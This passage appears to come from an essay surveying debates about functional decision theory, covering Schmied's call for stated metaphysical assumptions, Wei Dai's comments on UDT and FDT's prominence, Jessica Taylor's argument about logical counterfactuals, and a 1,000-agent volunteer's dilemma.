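Twelve days after proposing commitment theory, Schmied published *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. It considers an AI that someone blackmails the moment it is created, before it can commit to anything. The blackmailer predicted its behaviour without simulating it in detail, so it can't suppose that it is the simulation. Schmied sees three ways to make sense of FDT's advice to refuse:

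- Other branches of reality exist, and by refusing, the AI makes it less likely that anyone blackmails it there.
- Refusing changes the past, or makes the situation the AI is in impossible.
- The AI may be an abstract computation that determines what happens in the physical world, and not the physical machine.

Schmied finds something like this plausible but thinks most people do not. In Schmied's view, people argue about the meaning of "rational" when they really disagree about what exists, so FDT's supporters should state their assumptions openly. Schmied also criticises the 2017 paper for claiming that the theory works without any metaphysics.

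Several readers denied that FDT needs such assumptions. One argued that an agent following CDT in a deterministic world also considers acts it will never perform, without believing that they happen somewhere. Another pointed out that a poker player using an equilibrium strategy may roll a die and fold because of the result, even in a single game against an alien who will never return, and nobody thinks this requires other realities. Schmied answered that poker players normally benefit from their reputations, and that anyone who gave the same advice for the single game would be wrong. The example is also weaker than it looks, because a player at equilibrium rolls a die only to choose between moves with the same expected payoff. Folding therefore doesn't lower the player's average payoff, whereas refusing the blackmailer does lower the agent's.

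Wei Dai replied that the first UDT post had stated its metaphysics explicitly. It described an agent that cares about what happens in other programs, and it took seriously the idea that all mathematical structures exist. Dai agreed that the FDT paper had played down this metaphysics, and did not recall noticing that when reviewing the draft.

Dai had also paid little attention to how much more prominent FDT had become than UDT. FDT's rise now seemed to Dai "more sociopolitical than based on the merits". Dai knew of no strong argument for preferring FDT, and attributed its success mainly to its publication as an academic paper and to Yudkowsky's preference for logical counterfactuals. Dai had expected decision theory to advance quickly enough that it would not matter which version got published. Progress had since largely stalled, and people were using the theory to judge the whole community's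 intellectual competence.

Dai did not think that metaphysics would justify the harder part of the theory. If every possible world exists, it makes sense to keep caring about the world in which Omega's coin landed the other way. Applying the same reasoning to a digit of π would require impossible worlds to exist too, which seems to make no sense.

Schmied suggested that an agent's belief about the digit is just another experience, which might be mistaken. Calculating a digit takes time, so an agent could falsely remember that an odd digit was even. A reader replied with a passage from a 2023 draft by Martín Soto. The draft argued that Omega can find out what an agent would do if a coin had landed differently by running the agent's program and changing what it observes. But if the agent calculates the digit in its head, Omega has to falsify part of the agent's own reasoning, and nobody has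 a principled way to say which part. Schmied thought that some part of the computation must be finding the digit, and that identifying it was a technical problem, not a metaphysical one.

### Back to the formula

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, published in October 2026, Jessica Taylor argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that the problem of logical counterfactuals is philosophical as well as difficult. To avoid ambiguity, she defines FDT as the formula in the 2017 paper, a definition that excludes UDT and evidential versions. She thinks the problem has no solution because it is not well-posed.

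Taylor argues that FDT needs counterfactuals in which a particular program behaves differently on some input from how it really does. She also argues that no such counterfactuals exist, and concludes that nobody can adequately formalise FDT. Someone who uses "FDT" for a family of theories that includes evidential versions could accept all of this and still call FDT correct.

Even someone with the right graph may not know which rule to apply. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) imagines 1,000 identical deterministic agents that cannot communicate. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, and volunteers get nothing. Since all the agents must act alike, they each lose $1 by volunteering and nothing by refusing, so they refuse.

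Now give each agent a different serial number. In loops's view, an FDT agent that chooses a single action still refuses, because it treats agents with other numbers as independent, and everyone gets nothing. An agent that chooses a whole policy can do much better. If only number 1 volunteers, the average payoff is

(999 × $1,000,000 − $1) / 1,000 ≈ $999,000

The policy version also has a gap, because the outcome would be equally good if only number 2 or only number 3 volunteered, and the 2017 paper does not specify how to break the tie. If all the agents break it the same way, one of them pays $1 and gets nothing in return, while the other 999 become millionaires.
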